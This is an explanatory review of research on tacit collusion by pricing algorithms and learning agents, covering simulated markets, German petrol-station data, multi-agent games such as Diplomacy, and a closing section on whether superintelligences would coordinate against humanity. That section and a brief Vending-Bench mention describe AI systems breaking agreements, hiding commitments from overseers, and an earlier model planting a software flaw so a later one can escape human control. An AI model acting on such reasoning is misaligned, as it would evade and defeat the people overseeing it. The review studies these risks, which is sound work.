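Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy with the cut and 1.81 in the copy without it, it has matched the whole cut. Even a seller that cares only about today's profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, because that is the most profitable response to a cheaper rival. Tran and Yu call the response enforcement only if it is larger than this and cheating is unprofitable.

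They also checked whether an agent behaved the same way after a change of currency. Multiplying all prices by ten changes nothing that matters to a seller, so an agent that prices differently afterwards is probably following a fixed rule about numbers. When they tried the method on agents known to punish, it detected the punishment both in Q-learners and in language models that had been explicitly told to retaliate.

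The test covers only cuts that last one round. An agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes a persistent cheater would escape it.

### What training taught a small model

Tran and Yu then trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model plays several sessions from the same starting point, and training makes choices more likely if they earned more than the average across those sessions. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and ignored its rival. The behavior it learned depended on which opponent it trained against.

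When trained against a copy of itself, the model learned within 50 training steps to charge its cost plus half a unit, about the competitive price. It followed this rule even when its rival cut prices, and it still added half a unit when all other prices were ten times as large. Its training partner never cheated systematically, so training gave the model no reason to track the partner's price.

The second rival played tit-for-tat, always charging whatever the model had charged in the round before. Undercutting such a rival raises profit for one round and then lowers prices for both. The model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither copy responded when the other was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, so undercutting was profitable. In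 all three training runs, the model had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would punish, but had not learned to punish a rival's cuts.

The third rival undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half the rounds. A costly price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds, but the model never learned to wage one. It learned to match each cut instead. Two copies of the resulting agent also charged 2.00 and earned about the same as the pair trained against tit-for-tat. This time, each copy matched a forced 10 percent cut in full, and the cut lost the cheater money in the main run.

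The last two pairs charged the same price in nearly every round, so no one could have told them apart by their prices or profits. But only one pair could deter a cheater.

Enforcement was also unreliable, appearing in only four of the nine runs against the cheating rival, and only narrowly in two of those. In two other runs, copies of the model undercut each other into a price war. Small cuts raised profits even when the other seller matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers earn more at a slightly lower price. The model had learned only to protect itself from a cheat, but this behavior sometimes kept the price high when it met a copy of itself, even though no one had trained it to enforce anything.

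The model never learned to respond to a cheat with a price war, which would have earned more than matching, because it almost never tried one. Of the roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat in each run, only 5 to 23 were price wars, too few for training to reinforce. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to wage them in all four runs, but in three of those runs it did so only in situations like the ones where price wars had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

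### Models that nobody trained to trade

Most companies would use an off-the-shelf model. Of nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a seller that cared only about today's profit would have matched about 37 percent of the cut. It didn't do this when told to consider only the current round, which suggests that concern for later profits was part of the reason.

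Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance in so few sessions. When Fish and colleagues ran the same model 21 times with their cautious instructions, the average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price, and profits were 22 percent above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 therefore seems able to collude tacitly, but it does not do so reliably.

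The other models' high prices mostly came from rules that didn't depend on the market, such as sticking to particular numbers whatever the currency. Tran and Yu also repeated the statistical test that Fish and colleagues had used as evidence of punishment. An agent told to care only about the current round passed the test, so it can't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

The models' writing was an equally poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and some open models did in up to 16 percent, but only GPT-5.2 ever retaliated. Among Lee's sellers, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its notes and Claude in 4 percent, yet Claude's prices were higher and steadier.

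Tran and Yu found no punishment among untrained models in a trading market like the one Dou and colleagues studied, unless they had told the models to punish. When they let traders based on the model Qwen3-8B send one message per round, most messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. Small models trained in self-play could still look like a cartel in this market. At one level of market noise, they learned to place an order equal to the asset's value stated in the prompt, which happened to earn them as much as a cartel would. They placed the same orders when they traded alone.

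### Does collusion grow with capability?

A seller needs some skill to find a profitable price. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had each of five models set prices in a market with no competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, never did.

Comparisons between stronger and weaker models give mixed results on whether more capable models collude more. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, but with the same cautious instructions it earned a profit index of about 0.43, while GPT-4 came close to 1. But in Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 was the only model that punished cheating. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did not, even at the same reasoning effort. In their trading market, the stronger GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as theory predicts for competitors, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano traded as cautiously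 as a cartel.

Larger models didn't do better in training either. The smallest version of Qwen3 tested learned to enforce a high price against the cheating rival in four of nine runs, while versions with three to seven times as many parameters did so in one of five. Among untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were no more likely to try the price war.

Lee kept capability roughly constant by using only cheap models, but the profit index ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. Differences between companies' models at one level of capability can be larger than any trend with capability seen so far. They can also matter more than the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient agents raised prices by 36 percent and four raised them by only 11 percent. Lee's four Claude sellers, however, charged about 43 percent more than the competitive price.

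In the Vending-Bench Arena test, where agents could talk to each other, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times. It also broke more agreements than its two rivals combined.

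## Do pricing algorithms raise prices in real markets?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the software and simulated the customers. Real sellers have used pricing software for years, so economists can also study how prices changed after sellers adopted it. The most direct evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations with local competitors earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, but stations without local competitors did not.

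### Finding the stations that used software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change, and apps and websites show drivers the new price almost at once. A station's software can use the same information to track all its rivals' prices. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe a dataset of minute-by-minute prices at 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

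The data don't reveal which stations used pricing software. Trade publications reported that it became widely available in Germany in 2017, but vendors are secretive about their customers. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, list four signs in their summary of the accepted paper:

- how often the station changes its price in a day
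- how quickly it responds to a rival's price change
- how strongly its price responds to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responds to the local weather

For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, because a single change might only reflect a new manager. About 20 percent of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

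This method must misclassify some stations. A station that bought its software before 2016 would show no break, and one that changed its pricing habits for some other reason might show two breaks. But chance alone would not make the breaks cluster in the summer when the software reached the market.

### Separating the software from the stations that chose it

Simply comparing the margins of adopters with those of other stations may not isolate the software's effect, because adopters may differ in other ways that affect margins. A well-run station might be more likely to buy the software and might also have earned more without it. Another station might buy the software because a price war has broken out nearby.

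The researchers dealt with this by using an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but is not otherwise connected to its margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption more likely by training staff and paying part of the cost of new equipment, and it is unlikely to decide to do so because of conditions at one station. The researchers then measured how margins changed with the part of adoption that the brand explains. As a check in the draft, they repeated the calculation with the adoption share of a randomly chosen brand, and the effect disappeared.

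The method still assumes that headquarters didn't change anything else that mattered at the same time. If a brand rolled out the software and also told its stations to stop undercutting their neighbours, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of that instruction.

### Margins rose only where every station adopted

A station's margin is its price after tax minus the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov report that adoption increased margins by about 15 percent on average, but the effect depended on the competition. Treating each postal code as a separate market, the researchers found this pattern:

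| Stations in the market | Stations that adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Up by almost 40 percent |

The size of the last effect is uncertain. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, puts it at 30 percent. An early draft by Assad reported 28 percent for markets with exactly two stations, and the 2021 draft reported 38 percent. In the 2021 draft, the higher margin came with pump prices about 4 cents per litre higher, or about €2 more for a 50-litre tank.

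The software didn't raise margins at stations without competitors, which suggests that it raised them elsewhere by weakening competition. If it worked just by predicting demand better, it should have helped the stations without competitors too. Postal codes are a crude way to define a market, and the draft's figures imply that more than half of the stations that were alone in their postal code had another station within five kilometres. However, this should make the two groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differ.

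### Did the petrol software learn to collude?

According to the 2021 draft, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were learning, since the Q-learners in the Calvano experiment were also slow. But those Q-learners would have needed about eight years, even if they had set a new price every five minutes. Petrol software that learned to collude in one year must have learned much faster, perhaps because vendors train such software on past data before a station starts using it. Also, most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the data would include only about six months of higher margins for a typical market.

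Where all the stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching. Part of the result may come from the method, because the researchers identified adopters partly by their quick responses to rivals. But that wouldn't explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

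Quick matching can keep prices high without any learning. In 2015, Shell promised its German loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Two studies found that this quickly raised average petrol prices. A rival has little reason to cut its price if Shell will match the cut within half an hour. Assad and colleagues got the same results for pricing software when they left out Shell stations and their direct competitors. However, software that matches price cuts could have the same effect as Shell's promise.

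### Higher prices from speed alone

A fast seller can push prices up even if it never punishes a rival. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) uses hourly prices from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some more often than others, and the faster ones appeared to calculate their prices from their rivals' prices. An earlier draft, which used data on allergy products, describes the regular timing as consistent with software programmed to run at set times.

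The logit market from the earlier sections shows why speed matters. Suppose seller 1 can change its price only once a week, while seller 2 checks every hour and charges whatever earns it the most at that moment. Seller 1 knows that seller 2 will respond to any price it chooses. A price cut would win it few customers, because seller 2 would soon cut its price too. If seller 1 raises its price, seller 2 will raise its own price somewhat. Seller 1 therefore does best by charging more than the competitive price:

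| | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers at the competitive price | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Slow seller | 1.64 | 0.237 |
| Fast seller | 1.54 | 0.293 |

Both sellers earn more than they would at the competitive price, and the fast one gains more. But the fast seller is only maximising its current profit, and neither seller is passing up a profitable price cut for fear of a price war.

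A later version of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where one firm's better technology can raise the prices of all firms. It also shows that if every firm uses a fast algorithm, prices can reach collusive levels without the usual strategies of reward and punishment. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) concludes that regulators who look only for collusion will miss some of the harm, because a single firm with a superior algorithm can start it.

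The data support the assumptions of this argument better than its conclusion. Brown and MacKay observed how often the retailers changed their prices, but they had to use the model to estimate what the same retailers would have charged without their software.

Speed alone also only partly fits the German results. In the two-seller example, one fast seller is enough to raise both prices, but in Germany margins didn't rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. Speed should also have raised margins soon after adoption, but they took about a year to rise. Still, two fast programs could raise prices where one could not, and station owners might need a year to notice that price cuts no longer win them customers. The delay makes learning more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the software or the owners learned.

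### Sellers whose rules push prices back up

On Amazon, independent sellers of the same product appear on one page, and most sales go to whichever offer Amazon features, usually one of the cheapest. Many sellers use a repricing service, which changes their prices automatically. The seller typically chooses a pricing rule from a menu, so the program doesn't need to learn anything.

Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle. Each seller's program charges one cent less than the other's price but never less than $20, so both prices soon fall to $20. Then one seller switches to a resetting rule, which raises its price to $30 whenever the price reaches $20. The other program immediately goes up to $29.99, which is now enough to undercut its rival. The two programs undercut each other until they reach $20 again, and the cycle repeats. If the price falls at a steady rate, it now averages about $25.

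Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from online sellers to study such rules. Sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. But after a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both the competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Musolff measured these effects on different sets of products, so although the changes in market price are similar in size, we can't conclude that resetting cancels out the earlier fall.

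Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

This is good evidence that simple programs can raise real prices without exchanging messages. It is weaker evidence that learning agents will begin to coordinate unprompted, because people designed the resetting rules hoping that competitors would follow. The competitors' programs did follow, but only because a program that undercuts a rival also raises its price when the rival does.

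Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, argues that when real sellers use pricing algorithms, any price cuts are short-lived and give way to higher prices. This claim is too general, because such cycles are rare in Musolff's data. Fisher also argues that a pricing tool that lowered prices under all demand conditions could not be profitable. That may be true of a market as a whole, but a single seller can profit by cutting its price and taking customers from rivals.

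More recent work suggests that algorithms can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. If the programs learn to bid less against each other for advertising space, the sellers' costs fall, and the sellers may pass some of the savings on to customers. Zhao and Berman predict that this will happen where customers find it hard to compare products. They found a matching correlation in Amazon data from April 2024 to April 2025, but other differences between the products could explain it.

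### What kind of software was it?

Economists who study real markets can rarely examine the software and may know little about it. In December 2017, the trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that pricing software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations in Germany since that summer. But a2i told Assad and colleagues, who conducted the German study, that it had never been active there.

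Even if a2i's software had been in use, it may not have learned as the simulated agents did. According to a published description, it records prices, sales, traffic and weather, trains a neural network to predict results, and then sets prices. The description doesn't mention trying out prices that seem unprofitable, which Q-learners do constantly. Assad and colleagues note that it also leaves unclear whether the software takes future profit into account. In theory, a program that learns only from rivals' past behaviour and maximises its current profit can't reach a collusive equilibrium. But Baek and colleagues showed that sellers using a similar method can still drift up to high prices because they misread demand.

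Two competing stations may also have bought their software from the same vendor. The vendor could then use what it knows about one station to set prices at the other, or design its product so that its customers don't undercut each other. Plaintiffs in the United States have made similar allegations about software that prices rental housing and hotel rooms. If this happened in Germany, the vendor would be the cause of the higher margins, not independent programs that learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey petrol stations to find out which software they use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

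Harrington (2024) developed a statistical test for whether competing firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the same vendor's software. The average price that adopters charge should increase with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated, but should not depend on that number if they decided independently. In the small German markets, margins increased once every station had adopted. We don't know who supplied the software, so we can't tell whether this reflects a common vendor or separate programs responding to each other.

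There is even less evidence on language models. Lee (October 2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial", but the field studies Lee cites cover older kinds of software, and Lee tested language-model sellers in a simulation. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published field study of businesses that let language-model agents set their prices.

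A limit on price increases could help researchers learn how pricing software works in practice. Siemroth (2026) reports that in March 2026 the German economics ministry proposed letting petrol stations raise their prices only once a day but cut them as often as they liked. The ministry was responding to high oil prices, not to algorithms. Under such a rule, a station that joined a price war at noon couldn't return to its old price an hour later. If stations with pricing software then lost their extra margin, that would suggest the margin had depended on raising prices again soon after a price war.

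The German data make it much harder to dismiss high algorithmic prices as a quirk of simulated markets, because they cover petrol stations across a whole country, where costs change and customers can drive to another station. But the researchers couldn't force a real seller to cut its price the way Calvano and colleagues did with their programs. Without such a test or access to the code, they can't tell whether the higher margins come from learned collusion, fast price matching or a shared vendor.

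## Do learning agents form alliances against an opponent who fights back?

The customers in the pricing simulations can't fight back, but people who noticed AI systems working against them could. They might offer one system a reward for breaking with the others. So games in which the victim is also a player are a closer test of the concern about superintelligence than pricing games.

### Two against one

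In a three-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. Two players can do better together only at the third's expense, but each may be tempted to betray the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) calls this an alliance dilemma. The researchers randomly generated 1,000 simple three-player zero-sum games and found the dilemma in 54 percent of them.

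In one example, three players each pick heads or tails. If all three match, they split a prize equally. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. Suppose the third player always picks heads. The other two could both pick tails and get 1/2 each instead of 1/3. If you are one of them and your partner picks tails with probability $p$, tails earns you $p/2$ on average, while heads earns you $p/2+(1-p)/3$. Heads is better unless you are certain your partner will pick tails. The learning agents ended up picking heads unless they started out certain of tails.

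Hughes and colleagues then tried a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and, on each turn, must give one to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who swap chips can shut out the third and win half the prize each. Three agents that learned independently stopped giving each other chips, and each got a third of the prize. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied a second agent's moves, the second agent learned to give the program chips, and the two shut out the third player.

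So the agents could learn to return favours, but they couldn't establish the practice themselves. The game's fixed length may be part of the reason. It always ends after 15 turns, and nobody can repay a gift made on the last one, so cooperation unravels, as it does in repeated games with a known end. The pricing programs, by contrast, played without a fixed end.

In the next experiment, agents could offer each other contracts that named a partner and what both would do. If two offers matched, the game forced both agents to comply. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they reliably shut out the third. When all three could, they competed for a place in the winning pair, and rewards became erratic. An outsider is evidently harder to exclude when it can make counter-offers.

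In another version, agents were penalized for breaking contracts. They also learned to form alliances, but only because the researchers sometimes pushed them into signing contracts during training. Otherwise they would have learned early on that contracts only bring penalties. In both versions, agents make offers through a separate channel, so their alliances are explicit collusion.

### Recognising a partner by its moves

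In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, Goodman (2018) removed that communication channel. Two Q-learning agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against five scripted players, including one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move. Players were not told whom they were facing. The top scorer won everyone's points, and the two learners shared anything either of them won.

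The learners came to identify each other by their first two moves. The first agent defected and then cooperated, while the second cooperated in the opening round. After that, the second agent kept cooperating while the first defected, which gave the first enough points to win the tournament. The second agent was not this generous to any other player.

In 2004, programs from the University of Southampton won a prisoner's dilemma tournament with a similar scheme, but their designers had written the recognition code and programmed some of them to sacrifice themselves for others. Goodman's agents learned both recognition and sacrifice by trial and error. Seventeen of 20 training runs produced a winning pair. Agents from different successful runs, which had not trained together, could also win together in 58 percent of the pairings between those runs.

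Separate runs tended to find the same code because the opening moves also affected the score against the scripted players, and a different code would have scored lower. The agents also had an easier task than rival sellers do. They shared the prize, so neither had a reason to cheat the other, and their opponents never adapted. An opponent who worked out the code could presumably have used it to collect the helper's points.

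### Diplomacy without talking

In the board game Diplomacy, opponents do adapt. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence. Players can hardly win without such help, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages.

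Players in no-press Diplomacy cannot send each other messages, but they can still signal through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues explain in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) that a player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit. Some rules allow impossible orders, such as supporting an attack from a distant province. Such an order has no effect on the board, so it works only as a message. Support that helps an ally win a province is closer to tacit coordination.

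Paquette and colleagues measured how often support for another player made the difference between success and failure. In human games, the figure was 23.6 percent when players could talk privately and 7.7 percent when they couldn't. For an agent trained to imitate human games, it was 10.2 percent. Further training in self-play made the agent worse at cooperating. It supported other players more often, but the share of that support that made a difference fell to 5.3 percent.

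For the next few years, the best agents learned from records of human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) combined imitation of human players with planning one move ahead, and the resulting agent ranked among the top 2 percent of players on a popular website. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then introduced DORA, an agent trained by self-play alone. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to ally with.

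With seven players, DORA's success depended on who else was playing. A player as strong as the others would score 14.3 percent on average. One copy of Gray's agent scored only 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA, while one DORA scored 11 percent against six copies of Gray's agent. The six may have ganged up on the outsider, or the outsider may have failed to coordinate with them, since a supporting order is useless unless it exactly matches the move it supports. DORA did badly even among agents trained the same way. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start, a single agent from one run scored 3.2 or 7.5 percent against six from the other, depending on which run the single agent came from.

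The same team's next agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play but was penalized for straying too far from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested it in a 200-game tournament with one AI agent and six people in each game (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 regular participants, while DORA, which lacked their knowledge of human conventions, ranked 32nd.

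Language models also learn human conventions from text. But in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), models that could negotiate in Diplomacy often failed to change strategy after a betrayal or a new alliance, and OpenAI's o1 did worse with negotiation than without it. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Why a convention fails with a stranger

Suppose two agents each choose between two identical levers, and each earns $1 if both pull the same one. A pair that trains together will settle on one lever and win every time. One pair may settle on the left lever and another on the right. If those pairs then swap partners, all four agents lose every time, even though each still pulls the lever that worked before. The re-paired pricing agents had a similar problem.

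*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training agents to succeed with partners they have never met. Other-Play randomly swaps labels during training, so that one agent's left lever may be its partner's right lever. If two agents earn $1 only when they choose the same one of two identical levers, this can't help, and strangers still match half the time. Adding a third lever that pays $0.90 changes the result. Agents trained by ordinary self-play ignore it because the others pay more. Agents trained with Other-Play choose it because they can identify it from the payoffs alone, however the labels are swapped, which makes it a focal point. Strangers then earn $0.90 every time, instead of $0.50 on average.

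Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on each other's hints. A perfect score is 25.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
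| All of these | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one of the self-play pairs, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". They failed only because their conventions differed. Hanabi players win or lose together, so neither agent had a reason to cheat the other.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that Other-Play can leave several equally good solutions that don't work with one another. Agents can choose among them with a shared tie-breaking rule, but agreeing on an arbitrary rule is the kind of advance arrangement that Other-Play is meant to avoid.

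### Learning that takes other learners into account

Even agents with compatible conventions need a reason not to exploit each other. Ordinary learners often fail to find one because they treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for how the other agent will learn.

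Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' strategies and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the next step the other agent would take to improve its own payoff, and $\eta$ is the size of that step. The step depends on $\theta^1$, so the LOLA agent can influence what the other learns. For instance, if the LOLA agent cooperates only after the other has cooperated, the other learns that cooperating raises its payoff.

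Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners each lost 1.98 points per round on average, while two LOLA agents each lost 1.06, usually by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 points and the ordinary learner lost 1.54, so the method can also help an agent do better than its opponent.

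LOLA needed access to the other agent's internal parameters. In a harder game, the agents collected coloured coins and cooperated by leaving the other's colour alone. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, but this fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour.

Later methods relaxed these requirements. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a 2022 method in which an agent learns from experience how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The paper reports that language-model agents can also influence each other's learning, both to exploit and to cooperate. Another method, Advantage Alignment, encourages moves that help the other agent when recent play has gone better than expected, and discourages them when it has gone worse. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent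 Shaping* (2026), it works in complex settings with more than two agents. Special methods still seem to matter, since *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models play greedily in such games.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate when they played half of their games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, without knowing which was which. Agents that trained only against another learner defected, and so did agents that knew from the start whom they were facing.

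Weis and colleagues trace this to three steps. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to identify its partner during a game and adapt. Because it adapts, another agent can extort it by making cooperation its best option while taking the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

Language models also train on varied data and adapt within a conversation, so reciprocity might emerge among them without anyone designing it. But these experiments had only two players and no victim. A third player could use the same methods to win over one of the two.

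### Systems from different developers

Agents that learn by self-play have considerable difficulty forming alliances without communicating if they were trained separately. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, even agents from the same developer and method failed to work together when they came from different training runs. Goodman's agents did better with partners they had not trained with, but they played a very small game in which the scoring favoured one code.

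Current language models are less isolated from each other than those agents were. Developers train them on much of the same human text, so the same options may well stand out to models from different companies. In Lee's simulated market, Gemini and Claude sellers reached high prices together without exchanging messages, though their customers couldn't fight back. Developers may also have good reasons to make their systems compatible. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that must deal with each other in traffic. Agents that can coordinate with unfamiliar agents on the road might also be able to do so where people want them to compete.

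No published experiment appears to pit current models from different developers, with no way to communicate, against an opponent who can retaliate or offer one of them a better deal. Even such an experiment would not settle the question for superintelligences, which some researchers expect to cooperate by reasoning about each other, without being trained together.

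## Would superintelligences cooperate with each other against humanity?

The agents that played Diplomacy and Hanabi had trouble working with unfamiliar partners, even ones trained by the same method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligences to have no such trouble. In 2022 he argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Later that year Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, objected that nobody had made an explicit case for such collusion. He thinks people could arrange many superintelligent systems so that they don't collude, and then use them to make AI safer. The two later debated the question in public.

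### Why twenty rivals might act as one

Yudkowsky argues that the systems have reason to cooperate even though they want different things, because fighting each other would be wasteful and they could divide the resources that humans hold. If all twenty systems would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he thinks it presumptuous of less intelligent people to count on betrayal.

The systems also need a reason to trust each other. Yudkowsky expects each one to simulate a range of minds that the others might have, and to cooperate if those minds are likely enough to cooperate in return. This resembles the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, except that these systems would work with probabilities. Some add that good reasoners should become more alike as they improve, because there is a best action for a given goal and situation. One superintelligence could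 then predict another somewhat as it would predict a copy of itself. But two perfect reasoners with different goals or information will still act differently, so each would need to know a lot about the other.

If a superintelligence promises to share power with humans, they can't tell whether it means to. They will respond the same way whether it is honest or lying, so it gains nothing by being honest. Yudkowsky adds that if people could understand these systems well enough to join the deal, they wouldn't need twenty of them, because they could negotiate with one or build one that they knew would cooperate.

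Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power, discusses one of Yudkowsky's examples. One system secretly wants to make staples, and another, which secretly wants to make paperclips, has the job of checking the first one's code. The staple system hides in its code a commitment to share the world with the paperclip system, which can verify that commitment.

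Carlsmith points out that if the systems were neural networks like today's, the first would have to be able to rewrite its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the second would have to be able to read the commitment in them. The two would probably also have to hide from people that such reading was possible. Carlsmith finds these assumptions strong for systems only somewhat more capable than humans, though Yudkowsky usually has far more capable ones in mind. Because the hidden commitment is a message, this would be explicit rather than tacit collusion.

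In another of Carlsmith's examples, the AIs exchange no messages. One model could leave a hidden flaw in some software, and a later model could use the flaw to escape human control. The two can't bargain because the later model doesn't exist yet. The later model could also keep everything for itself once it has escaped.

Yudkowsky answers that the earlier model would help only if it predicted that the later one would help it in return. If that prediction is reliable, the later model gets its chance to escape because it is the kind of system that returns help. Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar case in philosophy. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will really pay once they reach town and the ride is over.

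Yudkowsky argues that humans can't join an alliance of superintelligences because they can't predict minds much more capable than their own, but an earlier model would have the same problem with its more capable successor. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whether deals between such models are feasible, but thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that they are.

A simpler argument for an AI alliance does not depend on unusual decision theory or readable code. Rival powers that distrusted each other have often exploited a weaker party together. They could negotiate often and in detail, while the weaker party seldom took part. Superintelligences could likewise exchange many offers and counter-offers in the time a person takes to make one proposal.

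The historical record is mixed, since colonial powers also often fought each other, and some colonised peoples fared better than others depending on which power they sided with. This argument is also about explicit collusion, so it would be much weaker if people could keep the systems from communicating, whereas Yudkowsky's argument from prediction would still apply.

### A coin toss for the world

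Systems with conflicting goals can still both gain by working together against humans. In one example from the debate, two systems each value control of the world at 1 and care about nothing else. Humans will shut both down unless the systems work together to remove them. If they succeed, they toss a coin for control, which gives each an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if they are shut down.

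| Outcome | System 1 | System 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System 1 gets control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 gets control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They remove the humans and toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In a zero-sum game, no outcome can be better than another for both players. Here both systems prefer the coin toss to being shut down, so the game isn't zero-sum, and rescaling the payoffs can't make it so. It would be zero-sum if each system disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, so that losing counted as −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down, and neither system would have a reason to join. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could build two systems with exactly opposite goals, because they have so little control over the goals a neural network acquires.

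One participant in the debate objected that the first row doesn't belong in the table because one of the systems will win in the long run, so the total is always 1 and the systems are pure rivals. But this holds only if humans can't shut the systems down, in which case humans can't do much to protect themselves either. The systems have the most to gain from an alliance when humans threaten both of them.

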